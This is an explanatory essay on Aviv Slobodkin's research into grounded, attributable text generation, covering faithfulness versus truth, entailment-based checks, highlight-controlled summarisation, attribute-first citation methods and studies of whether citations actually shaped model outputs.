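# Aviv Slobodkin's work on attribution, grounding and truthfulness in language models

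## Slobodkin's papers and what truthfulness means in them

Aviv Slobodkin is a researcher in natural language processing. He earned a bachelor's degree at the Technion in 2015 and a master's degree at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2021, with a thesis on machine translation under Omri Abend. He then became a doctoral student of Ido Dagan at Bar-Ilan University. In 2024 he described his research focus there as controlled and attributable text generation, and factuality. His later papers are on other topics. *RefVNLI* (2025), which he led during an internship at Google Research, introduces an automatic score for whether a generated image matches its written prompt and still shows the specific subject, such as a dog or bag, from a reference photograph. He has since worked on geospatial models. He coauthored *Earth AI* (2025), which is about a family of such models. In *Enabling Intrinsic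 Reasoning over Dense Geospatial Embeddings with DFR-Gemma*, Zhang, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) fed numerical descriptions of places directly into a language model. The most recent evidence of his position is from October 2026, when *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) gave his affiliation as Google Research and listed him among ten core contributors to a system that answers questions about the planet.

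Slobodkin's papers on text deal with truthfulness, and he wrote all of them with other people. The bibliography page *Aviv Slobodkin* has 25 entries from 2021 to April 2026, including three preprints of papers that are also listed in published form. Three papers matter most here, and he is first author of each, jointly with Eran Hirsch on the third. In *Controlled Text Reduction*, Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues (2022) had models turn marked passages of a document into a short coherent text. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked for signs inside a model that a question has no answer in the text supplied. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) tied each sentence of an output to short source passages. Slobodkin also led *Don't Add, Don't Miss* and *SummHelper* in 2023 and *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context*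 in 2024. In 2025 he was a co-author of *LAQuer*, led by Hirsch, and *Where Did That Come From?*, led by Ori Ernst. Any account of Slobodkin's own view is therefore a reconstruction from joint work, since nobody outside the group can tell which sentences he wrote.

### Faithful and true

The text papers mostly concern grounded generation, in which a model receives source documents and writes a summary, answer or other text whose content should come from them.

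> **Source A:** The bridge opened in 1932. Inspectors found cracks in March, and the city closed it.
>
> **Source B:** Repairs will take two years.

Suppose a model writes "The city closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks." That sentence is faithful, meaning it agrees with the source. "Cracks found in 1932 closed the bridge" is unfaithful. All its words appear in Source A, but it gives the year the bridge opened as the year the cracks were found.

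Truthfulness, unlike faithfulness, is agreement with the facts of the world. Suppose Source A has the year wrong, and the bridge opened in 1931. A model that writes "The bridge opened in 1932" is then faithful to its source, but its statement is false. A model might instead write "The bridge opened in 1931", perhaps because the right date was in its training data, and that statement would be true but unfaithful to the source.

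| Output | Faithful to the sources? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The city closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks. | Yes | Yes |
| Cracks found in 1932 closed the bridge. | No | No |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | Yes | No |
| The bridge opened in 1931. | No | Yes |

The case in the last row does occur in practice. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by models and one by a journalist. Three annotators marked the hallucinations in every summary, meaning spans of text that the article does not support. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the document, as the sentence about cracks in 1932 does, while extrinsic hallucinations add material that the document lacks. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the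 extrinsic hallucinations were also factually wrong.

That leaves a small remainder of additions that were true. One model dated a London mayoral election to 2016, correctly, though the article never mentioned the year. (The models in that study are very old by now, so the rates should not be carried over to current systems. The categories still hold.)

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues thought it acceptable if it makes for a better summary and fits both the document and background knowledge. There is a decent case for this, since someone who knows a sport writes better reports on it. Slobodkin and colleagues set a stricter rule in 2022. In their task, the output must cover all of the highlights (the marked spans of the source) and add only as much surrounding context as coherence requires. Under that rule, "The bridge opened in 1931" is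 an error, and so is any other outside fact, however well known. The strict rule makes outputs much easier to check, since a checker needs only the source. The drawback appears in the third row of the table, where the checker passes a wrong date.

### Entailment as the test

The standard notion for deciding whether a sentence agrees with a source is textual entailment. Dagan, Slobodkin's doctoral supervisor, set out the task with Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini for a competition whose papers are collected in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). By their definition, a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the meaning of the hypothesis from the meaning of the text. The relation is directional. "Inspectors found cracks in March" entails "Inspectors found cracks", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer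 one.

This kind of entailment is looser than entailment in logic, because it relies on ordinary understanding of language and common background knowledge. But the rules for human annotators still require the whole hypothesis to follow from the text. If a reader could not infer one part of it, the pair is false. For example, "The city closed the bridge and the mayor apologised" does not follow from a text that supports only the closure.

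The second rule allows inferences that are very probable but not certain. In the organisers' example, the text describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have survived until 1994, but they marked the pair as true because the context seems to imply that he died in 1993. Similarly, in the bridge example, Source A dates the cracks to March but doesn't date the closure. Most readers would probably say that it entails "The city closed the bridge in March", but the city might have waited until April. Two careful annotators could easily disagree about such cases, so any measure of faithfulness that rests on entailment is somewhat imprecise.

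Models that make the judgement automatically are called natural language inference (NLI) models. The example shows their advantage over simpler measures such as ROUGE, a long-standing score for summaries. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference summary written by a person. If the reference is "The city closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks", the false sentence about 1932 shares five of its seven words with that summary. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE or BERTScore, which compares words by learned similarity instead of exact match.

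But an NLI model compares one text with another. Source A has the wrong year, so even a perfect NLI model would label "The bridge opened in 1932" as supported and the correct date as unsupported.

### Attribution and abstention

Attribution is a link from a piece of output to the source text that supports it. The human evaluation in *Attribute First, then Generate* builds on the definition that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) gave in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Let *s* be a statement that a reader can interpret once a time *t* is fixed, and let *P* be some parts of a body of texts, for instance two sentences from a news archive. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The system must also supply *P*. The time matters for sentences such as "The bridge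 opened over ninety years ago", which was false in 2020 and is true in 2026.

Many sentences cannot be understood alone. The reader of "It will take two years" needs to know what "it" is, so Rashkin and colleagues have annotators judge the sentence's meaning in context, here "Repairs to the bridge will take two years". Source B alone does not quite support even that, because it never mentions a bridge, so a reader has to accept that the two sources are about the same thing.

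A sentence can be faithful to its sources and still be badly attributed. Suppose a model correctly draws from its sources that the city closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks, but cites Source B, which doesn't support this. The sentence is faithful to the sources as a whole, but the attribution is bad. If the model cites nothing, the sentence is just as faithful, but the reader has to search for the support. A well-attributed claim can also be false. "According to Source A, the bridge opened in 1932" is a correct statement about Source A even if the date is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided absolute judgements of factuality and left the quality of the source to separate measures. The citation still helps readers check the date, because they can see that it rests on Source A alone and look into whether Source A is reliable.

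Neither Source A nor Source B answers the question "Who designed it?", so the right response is to abstain by saying that the text does not contain the information. In their 2023 experiments, Slobodkin and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if the accompanying passage does not contain the answer, even if another source does. An engineering library, for example, could probably supply the name of the bridge's designer. Slobodkin and colleagues leave the open-domain setting, where a model has no fixed passage, to future work.

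Their main measure is also narrow, recording only whether the model tried to answer. If a model responds to "Who designed it?" with a name, that counts as a failure to recognise an unanswerable question, even if the name is right. If it responds to "When did the bridge open?" with "1950", that counts as a success whether or not the date is right, because the text contains an answer and the model attempted one. (They scored the correctness of answers separately.) The measure is a reasonable way to isolate one ability, but a model can score high on abstention and still get many of the answerable questions wrong.

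### Which of these the papers are about

The terms in Slobodkin's papers do not always match the distinctions above. In 2022 Slobodkin and colleagues wrote of keeping a text faithful to its source document, which is faithfulness in the sense used here. In 2024 Slobodkin and colleagues used "factuality verification" for checking for errors "in model outputs compared to source texts", though the term suggests a check against the world. The 2023 study has "Finding Truths in the Hidden States" in its subtitle, where the truth is that a passage lacks the answer. When Slobodkin and colleagues conclude there that "the true answer is not lagging too far behind", they mean the reply that the question has no answer.

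These papers measure truthfulness almost entirely by comparing an output with a supplied text. This comparison covers most of what matters in a summary of a court judgment or a set of product reviews, because the source is the authority on its own contents, but only part of what matters in an answer to a question about the world.

### Evidence for a common thread

Do the three papers belong together? There are two passages that bear on this.

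The first is in the introduction to *Controlled Text Reduction*. Slobodkin and colleagues argue for separating content selection, which means deciding which parts of the source to express, from the writing itself. One benefit they list is that researchers could study each step "without the need for probing". A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activations, and it was the usual tool for studying models that select content and write in one pass. One of the examples they cite is a probing paper that Slobodkin wrote in 2021 with Leshem Choshen and Abend. That paper showed how fragile such results can be. By varying how much context the test examples required, the three could get 196 different rankings of the same seven tasks. The 2022 proposal may have been a response to that experience, though Slobodkin and colleagues don't give this as their reason.

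If there was a turn away from probes, it did not last, because the 2023 study relies on them. One can reconcile the two papers, since an ordinary model has no separate step for deciding whether a question has an answer, so only its internals can be inspected. This is an interpretation that does not appear in either paper.

The second passage, from the survey of related work in the 2024 paper, is more direct. Slobodkin and colleagues describe attributed generation there as "part of a broader endeavor to address hallucinations" and to make model outputs more trustworthy. They cite the unanswerability study as one of the strategies for identifying and mitigating hallucinations, and they cite *Controlled Text Reduction* in a later paragraph about planning a text before writing it. This is the closest they come to stating that the three papers belong to one effort, but it is still weak evidence.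 The unanswerability study is one of five works in its list, the 2022 paper appears under a different heading, and authors routinely cite themselves in such surveys.

The papers are not presented as a single programme. In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues called their work preliminary and warned against taking the results as a general solution to hallucination in question answering. But all three papers address cases where a model's output departs from the text it was given, and a reader who sees only the output can't tell where or why. That is enough to justify reading them together, though it is harder to say whether this common thread is Slobodkin's in particular. Dagan, the only other person who co-wrote all three, had been working on whether one text supports another since at least 2005.

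## Choosing the content before writing the text

A model that summarises a document in one pass selects content as it writes and leaves no record of its selection. Controlled Text Reduction, the task that Slobodkin and colleagues defined in 2022, separates these steps. A person or another model first highlights the content to include, and the writing model then only has to turn the highlights into a coherent text.

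In the bridge example, suppose someone highlights "Inspectors found cracks" and "the city closed it" in Source A. A good output would be "The city closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks." Neither highlight mentions a bridge, so the model needs the sentence before them to resolve "it." The model therefore receives the whole document, with markers around each highlight.

Slobodkin and colleagues tested how much the rest of the document matters. Crowd-workers rated the fluency of three texts for each of 100 documents, on a scale from 1 to 5. Highlights joined together scored 2.76, model output based on the highlights alone scored 3.12, and model output based on the highlights in their document scored 4.58. The group also inspected its data by hand and judged that 74% of the document-summary pairs needed the context to connect the highlights properly.

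But a model that sees the whole document can also use parts that nobody highlighted. To measure how often this happened, the group took ten documents, split the outputs into single facts and searched for each fact by hand. With highlights, 85.1% of the facts in the output were somewhere in the document, against 80.9% for a model trained to summarise without them. The share found in the highlights rose from 29.9% to 52.5%, and the share of highlighted facts that appeared in the output rose from 27.3% to 45.7%. The highlights therefore influenced what the model wrote, but nearly half of the facts in its output still came from outside them, and it left out more than half of the highlighted facts.

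About a third of the errors against the document came from highlights that the model had combined wrongly. Suppose the highlights are "in 1932", "Inspectors found cracks" and "the city closed it", and the model writes "The city closed the bridge in 1932 after inspectors found cracks." Every piece of that sentence comes from a highlight, and the mistake is in how they are joined, so a better selection would not have prevented it. (Ten short summaries contain perhaps 200 facts, so a third of the errors is probably ten or twenty cases. The exact fraction shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

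### Where the highlights came from

Writing a new text for every set of highlights would have been expensive, so trained crowd-workers started from existing summaries of news articles and marked the phrases in each article that the summary's facts came from. This produced 488 document-summary pairs for development and testing and cost about $1,400. The highlights therefore always reflect what a professional summariser thought important, while a real user could mark any detail. Slobodkin and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that the data covers only news and might not carry over to legal documents, medical documents or meeting minutes.

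The training set was much larger, and an alignment model marked the highlights in it. When checked against human marking, about two thirds of the words the model highlighted were correct, and it found about two thirds of the words people had highlighted. The writing model therefore learned from many examples in which the target text skipped a highlight or included something unmarked, which may partly explain why it followed highlights so loosely.

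### Making the model keep to the highlights

A year later, in *Don’t Add, don’t Miss*, Slobodkin, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this. They switched to a different base model, Flan-T5, and changed the training data, the training procedure and the way the trained model generates text.

They estimated that the highlights and summaries in the old training data disagreed by roughly 30%, so they kept the highlights and asked GPT-4 to write new texts to match. They gave it two worked examples in the prompt and had it list the highlights, merge them sentence by sentence, and then write the final version.

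The second change was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, called rewards, given to its own outputs. The reward here was ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the highlights, and it drops when the output leaves something out. Dividing by the number of words in the output instead gives precision, which drops when the output adds something. Training alternated between recall and precision as the reward. In each round the model wrote outputs for the training documents, all outputs so far were sorted by reward into eight quality bands, and the model trained on them with the band attached as a label. A penalty kept it close to the original model so that it still wrote fluently. In use, the finished model is given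 the label of the top band.

The third change was to decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each candidate token, the modified procedure has the model draft the rest of the summary and compares the draft with the highlights. The candidate's score is then

log *P*(prefix | document) + λ × ROUGE-L(full draft, highlights)

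where the prefix is the output so far, including the candidate, and λ sets how much the highlights count. A token that is likely in itself can lose if it leads towards a summary that strays. This is slow, since the model writes an entire draft for every candidate at every step, and Slobodkin and colleagues concede that it may be impractical in production.

They repeated the manual count of facts on ten test documents:

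| System | Output facts found in the highlights | Highlighted facts found in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier type of model, original data | 65.8% | 72.9% |
| Flan-T5, original data | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| Flan-T5, GPT-4 data | 79.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 data and reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4 data and controlled decoding | 85.6% | 91.3% |
| All three | 83.4% | 92.3% |

(The first row is higher than the 2022 figures because the group used a larger version of the old model and drew new documents.)

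The GPT-4 data clearly helped most, especially with omissions. On top of that, reinforcement learning mainly improved coverage and controlled decoding mainly improved faithfulness, though a two-point difference in this table is only about four facts. Using both gave results in between. Even in the best row, about one fact in seven came from outside the highlights.

On the full test set, ROUGE-L against the highlights rose from 54.4 to 86.4. I put less weight on that than on the manual count because the reward and the decoding procedure are both designed to increase ROUGE-L. The score can also be badly wrong for single sentences. For the earlier highlights "Inspectors found cracks" and "the city closed it", the good output, "The city closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks", reverses their order. The longest shared sequence is therefore three words, which gives 43% recall and 33% precision.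 "Inspectors found cracks and the city closed it in 1932" has the wrong date but gets 100% recall and 70% precision.

This matters for the comparison with GPT-4, which scored 75.1 when prompted directly, while the small model trained on its outputs scored 79.9. The small model may have scored higher simply because it copied more closely. Raters found GPT-4's texts the most coherent, but the manual count did not include them.

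### Several documents at once

*Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (Slobodkin, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) extended the task to sets of documents. Each of its 1,000 examples contains eight reviews of a hotel or other business, with highlights, and a text that fuses the highlights. Reviews repeat and contradict each other, so the rules are looser than in the single-document task. An output may turn "great sushi" into "great food", or merge clean beds, spotless bathrooms and clean windows into "the rooms are clean". The annotators also linked "the beds were clean" on its own to "the rooms were clean", which a strict judge of entailment would probably reject.

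ROUGE works poorly here because it measures word overlap, and a text that makes a point once shares few words with eight reviews that each phrase it differently. The group therefore built two measures. For faithfulness, an NLI model estimates whether the highlights, taken together, entail each sentence of the output. For coverage, a second model predicts whether the output contains each highlight. The group created training data for this second model by deleting sentences from the reference texts. Deleting the sentence that expressed a highlight produced a negative example, and deleting an unrelated sentence produced a positive one.

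Three of the authors then scored 100 outputs by hand. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The new faithfulness measure reached 0.67 against the human scores, compared with 0.49 for ROUGE-L precision. For coverage, the figures were 0.50 and 0.38. Both are improvements, but a correlation of 0.50 still leaves a lot of disagreement. The coverage model was trained only on hotel and business reviews, so it may not work on other kinds of text.

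By these measures, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 scored 72.8 for faithfulness and 86.4 for coverage with highlights, and 53.7 and 76.9 without them. Coverage without highlights is surprisingly high, perhaps because reviews of one hotel mostly make the same points and any decent summary will include them. GPT-4, given one example, scored 81.6 and 85.6 and again wrote the most coherent texts. Reinforcement learning, which had helped in 2023, this time lowered faithfulness to 54.0 and coverage to 82.0, even though the reward consisted of these same two measures. Slobodkin and colleagues do not explain the drop and call for a closer look at the reward.

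### Who makes the selection

All of this work starts with highlights that have already been chosen. In a real system, a person or a model has to choose them, and the group tried both.

*SUMMHELPER* (Slobodkin, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that suggests highlights, lets the user accept, reject or add to them, and then writes the summary and shows which source text each sentence matches. Six people used both the tool and a plain version that only let them edit a finished automatic summary. They took 11.1 minutes on average with the tool and 7.0 with the plain version. The extra time went into reading. With the plain version, four of the six skimmed the article and accepted the summary almost unchanged. The participants were acquaintances of the authors, and the study did not measure whether summaries made with the tool contained fewer errors.

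The other option is to tell a model in words what to select. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (Amar, Shapira and colleagues, 2025, with Slobodkin as third author) brought six existing selection tasks into one format, where the input is the source text plus an instruction such as "extract all sentences related to the government response". The best system, GPT-4 with two examples in its prompt, scored 52.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous words. Some of that shortfall reflects reasonable disagreement about what belongs in a selection, but a writing model that followed GPT-4's highlights perfectly would still have carried over many mistakes.

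### Is the separation worth it?

Separating the two steps is meant to make the output easier to control and to check. The same writing model can serve many purposes if it is given different highlights. A checker can compare the output with a few phrases instead of a long document, and those phrases can also serve as citations. I think this is basically right, but both benefits require the writing model to keep to the highlights. With the 2022 model, a checker who looked only at the highlights would have found no support for nearly half of the facts in its output, even though most of those facts were in the document.

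A bad selection is a more serious problem, because it can produce a text that is faithful but misleading. Suppose someone highlights "The bridge opened in 1932" and "Inspectors found cracks in March" but not the bridge's closure. The sentence "Inspectors found cracks in March in the bridge, which opened in 1932" then gets perfect scores for faithfulness and coverage, but a driver who reads it will assume that the bridge is open. The coverage score can't reveal the omission, because it is measured only against the highlights.

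*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) documents a related effect in recent models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A score that measures only whether each claim has support rewards models for saying less. When the score also counted how much of a complete reference the output covered, the ranking of the models changed in all three languages tested. One advantage of choosing the content separately is that anyone who looks at the highlights can see what was left out, whereas finding omissions in a one-pass summary requires comparing it with the whole source.

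It is less clear whether strong models still benefit from the split. Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, compared a single prompt with a pipeline that extracts key points from ten news articles, picks a varied subset with a statistical method and has the model rewrite that subset as a summary. They scored each summary by the share of questions about the articles that it answered correctly. The pipeline raised this share from 33% to 47% for GPT-3.5, from 24% to 37% for Llama 3.1 and from 48% to 59% for Claude 3 Sonnet, but only from 55% to 58% for GPT-4o, which had scored highest with the single prompt. GPT-4o gained more on a larger set of machine-written questions, from 48% to 55%, but still the least of the four models.

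Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, had models pick important sentences in one call and write the summary in a second, with the document still available. On long government reports, this raised an entailment-based consistency score for Qwen3-32B from 48.1 to 60.8. The share of individual facts supported by the report hardly changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%, but the two-call summaries were over a third longer, so they probably contained more supported facts in total. When the model selected and wrote in one call, that share was 86.4%, lower than with direct prompting, so asking a model to "highlight first" in the same prompt may not be a substitute for two separate calls.

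In the newest comparison, *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to answer questions about long documents by first quoting evidence and then summarising it. The model averaged 32.6 on seven benchmarks, ahead of larger open models such as Qwen3.8-27B at 22.4. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 scored about 43 without any such training. All models were limited to about 4,000 tokens of output, which probably lowered the scores of those that reason at length. In a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-Flash, adding the model's own summary of about 1,000 tokens to the document raised accuracy from 72.6% to 85.9%, but adding a summary of about 140 tokens lowered it to 69.3%.

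The writing step, at least, seems to have become easier. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 turned lists of selected claims into coherent answers. By an automatic measure, they kept between 95% and 104% of the information, and the scores above 100% suggest the measure is a little noisy. The models received complete claims with no surrounding document, so they didn't have to interpret fragments and couldn't borrow from unselected text. The measure also doesn't show how much information they added.

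None of these studies tests the strongest models of 2026 on the same task with and without a separate selection step, so it remains unclear whether that step still helps. I suspect the gain in quality will keep shrinking as models get better at choosing content themselves. The case for letting a person choose is stronger, because even a perfect summariser can't identify which details of an article a particular reader needs until the reader points to them.

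## Linking each statement to the passage that supports it

Highlights show which parts of the sources went into a text, but not which sentence each part was used for. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin and colleagues divide the task into three steps, and the model picks the source spans for each sentence before it writes anything. Those spans become the sentence's citation.

In the bridge example, the model first copies out the spans it wants to use, say "Inspectors found cracks", "the city closed it" and "Repairs will take two years". A program looks for each span in the sources and drops any that it cannot find. Next, the model sorts the spans into ordered groups, one for each planned sentence. The first two spans could form group *C*₁ and the third *C*₂. Finally, the model writes one sentence per call, aiming for the sentence with the highest probability

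*p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁)

where *s*₁ to *s*ᵢ are the sentences so far and *C*ᵢ₊₁ is the next group. From *C*₁ it might write "The city closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks." From that sentence and *C*₂ it might then write "Repairs to it will take two years." The first sentence cites two spans in Source A, and the second cites Source B.

The earlier sentences are included to make the text cohesive. Slobodkin and colleagues compared 113 sentences written with and without them, and about 30% were more cohesive with them, mostly because of better back-references. Without them, the model gave the length of the Ohio River twice in a row. But back-references also make citations harder to judge. For example, Source B never mentions the bridge that "it" refers to.

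In the prompting version, the model also receives the source text around the highlights, which the formula omits. It can include content from that text, as the models in Controlled Text Reduction did.

### Citing before, during or after writing

The main baseline was ALCE, a 2023 method by Tianyu Gao and colleagues in which a model cites whole documents by adding bracketed numbers as it writes. Slobodkin and colleagues compared their method with ALCE using AIS ("Attributable to Identified Sources"), the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. People judge the support, following the framework of Rashkin and colleagues. AutoAIS uses an NLI model instead.

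| | Summaries, ALCE | Summaries, Attribute First | Answers, ALCE | Answers, Attribute First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported sentences (AIS) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Time to check support | 47 s | 22 s | 59 s | 35 s |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | not rated | not rated | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Cited text per sentence, in tokens | 844 | 75 | 2,153 | 48 |

Fact-checking became much faster in both tasks, but support improved only for answers. Each of the paper's headline figures applies to only one task. The paper reports cutting fact-checking effort by over 50%, but the reduction was 53% for summaries and 41% for answers. Its citations are 45 times shorter than ALCE's for answers and 11 times shorter for summaries.

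The annotators in this evaluation judged a shortcut version, in which the model groups the spans and writes all the sentences in a single call. AutoAIS scores suggest that the full three-step version would have done better on summaries (79.5% against 72.8%) and worse on answers (78.7% against 89.3%). The judgements were also fairly noisy, with agreement between annotators at 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

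ALCE's score of 87.6% for answers may be too high. It left 26.9% of the sentences in its answers without a citation, while Attribute First left none. If the annotators had counted all of those sentences as failures, ALCE could hardly have scored that high, so its score probably covers only the sentences with a citation.

Slobodkin and colleagues also tried having a model write the text first and add citations afterwards. The model turned each sentence into questions and searched the sources for four-sentence passages relevant to them. These citations were roughly two to three times as long as those of the shortcut version. Their AutoAIS was 67.8% for summaries, five points below the shortcut version, and 50.2% for answers, 39 points below it.

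Slobodkin and colleagues respond to the weaker support in summaries by noting that about 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and that the missing details were usually in the same source sentence or the next one. For instance, one summary sentence names Obama, while its citation mentions only "the president". Readers can also check the full document, though this takes time not counted in the 22 seconds. This is a fair answer for the 42%, but it doesn't address the other 63 or so sentences.

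The method is also slower and more expensive to run, because it calls the model several times. The shortcut version took about 50 seconds per summary, compared with 9 for ALCE, and about 10 seconds per answer, compared with 7. Errors can also pass from one step to the next. Slobodkin and colleagues point out that the later steps can filter out irrelevant spans, but those steps cannot restore a span the first step missed.

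### Smaller claims and wrong claims

A sentence often makes several claims, and a reader may doubt only one of them. In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) proposed letting readers mark any part of the output and get the source text for that part alone. If a reader marks "closed the bridge", the system rewrites it as a statement that makes sense by itself, "The city closed the bridge", and then uses a language model to find the source spans that support it. If the source reads "the city closed it", those spans must also include the earlier mention of the bridge, to show what "it" refers to.

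Models often failed at this. Hirsch and colleagues simulated the readers by having GPT-4o split each output into facts, 2.6 per sentence on average. For summaries without citations, the method cut the text to read from the full sources, about 1,680 content words, to 32 words. But in a small sample that the researchers checked by hand, the share of facts with full support fell from 91.5% to 39.0% for summaries and from 90.9% to 59.5% for answers. In one case, the system found the issues at a confirmation hearing but not that the hearing was for the Supreme Court.

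Attribute First has the same weakness. Its citations supported 80.3% of the facts in summaries as worded, as measured by AutoAIS, but only 58.0% once a model had spelled out what words such as "it" referred to. The lower figure may slightly understate the support, since readers can often work out the reference themselves. Still, a citation should let readers catch a summary that attaches a true statement to the wrong bridge.

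How much reading would perfect links save? In a dataset with links made by people, a single fact needed 128 characters of source text and a whole sentence needed 231, a saving of 45%. (The paper gives 54%, but it compares the 128 with a figure for a different setting.)

Most attribution methods leave an unsupported sentence without a citation, so the reader can't tell whether the model invented it or garbled something real. In *Where Did That Come From?*, Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) therefore had annotators link wrong statements too, which they call error-tolerant attribution. For example, "Cracks found in 1932 closed the bridge" would link to both sentences of Source A, where the reader would see that the bridge opened in 1932.

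The annotators worked on 300 machine-written summaries of dialogues and meetings. Two experts then sorted the unfaithful sentences in 45 of them. Of these sentences, 11% contradicted a source sentence and 36% closely resembled one but changed some detail. For another 36%, the experts could identify only where in the source the information should have appeared, and for 17% they found no relevant passage. A link can therefore show readers what went wrong in about half the cases, and in the rest it mostly shows that something is missing.

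Four research students checked 76 summary sentences, with or without the links, to test whether the links help. The links cut the average checking time from 108 to 76 seconds (30%) and raised accuracy from 78% to 82%. Although Ernst and colleagues call this a long-document setting, the documents in the dataset average only about 950 words, so the saving could be larger for a longer report. The links can also help a model correct its text. Llama 3.1 8B fully corrected 65% of 20 wrong sentences when given only the linked passages, against 15% with the whole document. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with the passages alone (30% against 45%), so the benefit may be limited to weaker models.

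### Did the passage shape the sentence?

A model asked for the capital of Germany will probably answer "Berlin" whatever documents come with the question. If it cites a document that says so, that document supports the answer but may not have influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and causally influenced it. Faithfulness here refers to the model's own process, not to whether an output agrees with its source. An earlier paper, *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023), made a similar distinction, but its causal sources were training data, not documents in the prompt.

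Attribute First's citations are more likely to be causal than ALCE's, because the model picks the spans first and then writes with them marked in its input. The spans probably influence the output, but this isn't proven, since the model could pick spans to match an answer it has already formed. In the human evaluation, one summary sentence in five contained something that its spans did not fully support, so something else must have contributed to those sentences.

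One could test whether a statement comes from the cited source by changing the source. If the date in Source A were changed to 1935 and the model still wrote "The bridge opened in 1932" with a citation to Source A, the date must have come from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues list passing this kind of test as a condition that any causal citation should meet, but Slobodkin and colleagues did not test their method this way.

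Wallat and colleagues tested a different requirement, that irrelevant text should not attract a citation. They had Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words of each answer into another document and ran the model again. When the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. The 57% is the highest result from three conditions on a single model.

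Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and worked out how often it would have cited the passage without the planted words. The planted words led the model to cite the passage for about one claim in seven on two sets of Wikipedia questions, one in eleven on a third, and one in thirty-four on questions about web text. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

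The experiment shows that a crude word match can be enough to change which passage the model cites. It can't show that the model never used the Ledger article, because the model might have taken the answer from it and then chosen the citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

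There is some evidence that answering and citing are partly separate processes inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with a relevant and an irrelevant document, and copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed its tendency to cite. An important signal was that the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. When they amplified by 20% the components that favour citing, the model added over 90% of the citations it had wrongly omitted, with almost no effect on its answers. The questions were simple and about single facts, so larger models and longer texts may work differently.

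A reader checking one sentence has what they need if the cited passage supports the claim, however the model arrived at it. Whether the passage caused the model to write the sentence matters more for predicting what the model will do next. If someone corrects an error in Source A and runs the model again, a sentence that depended on Source A should change, but one that came from the model's memory may not.

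### Citations in deployed systems

Many deployed systems do not meet even the weaker standard of support. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of search engines and "deep research" agents that write long reports from the web, found that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes higher figures from another benchmark, from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The ranges are hard to compare because the tasks differ, and the systems have changed since.

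In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three leading open-source research systems. They used a prompt adapted from LAQuer to trace each claim back through the agents that had handled it. They also measured citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that have a supporting one. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. This measure is stricter than citation accuracy because it counts a missing citation as a failure.

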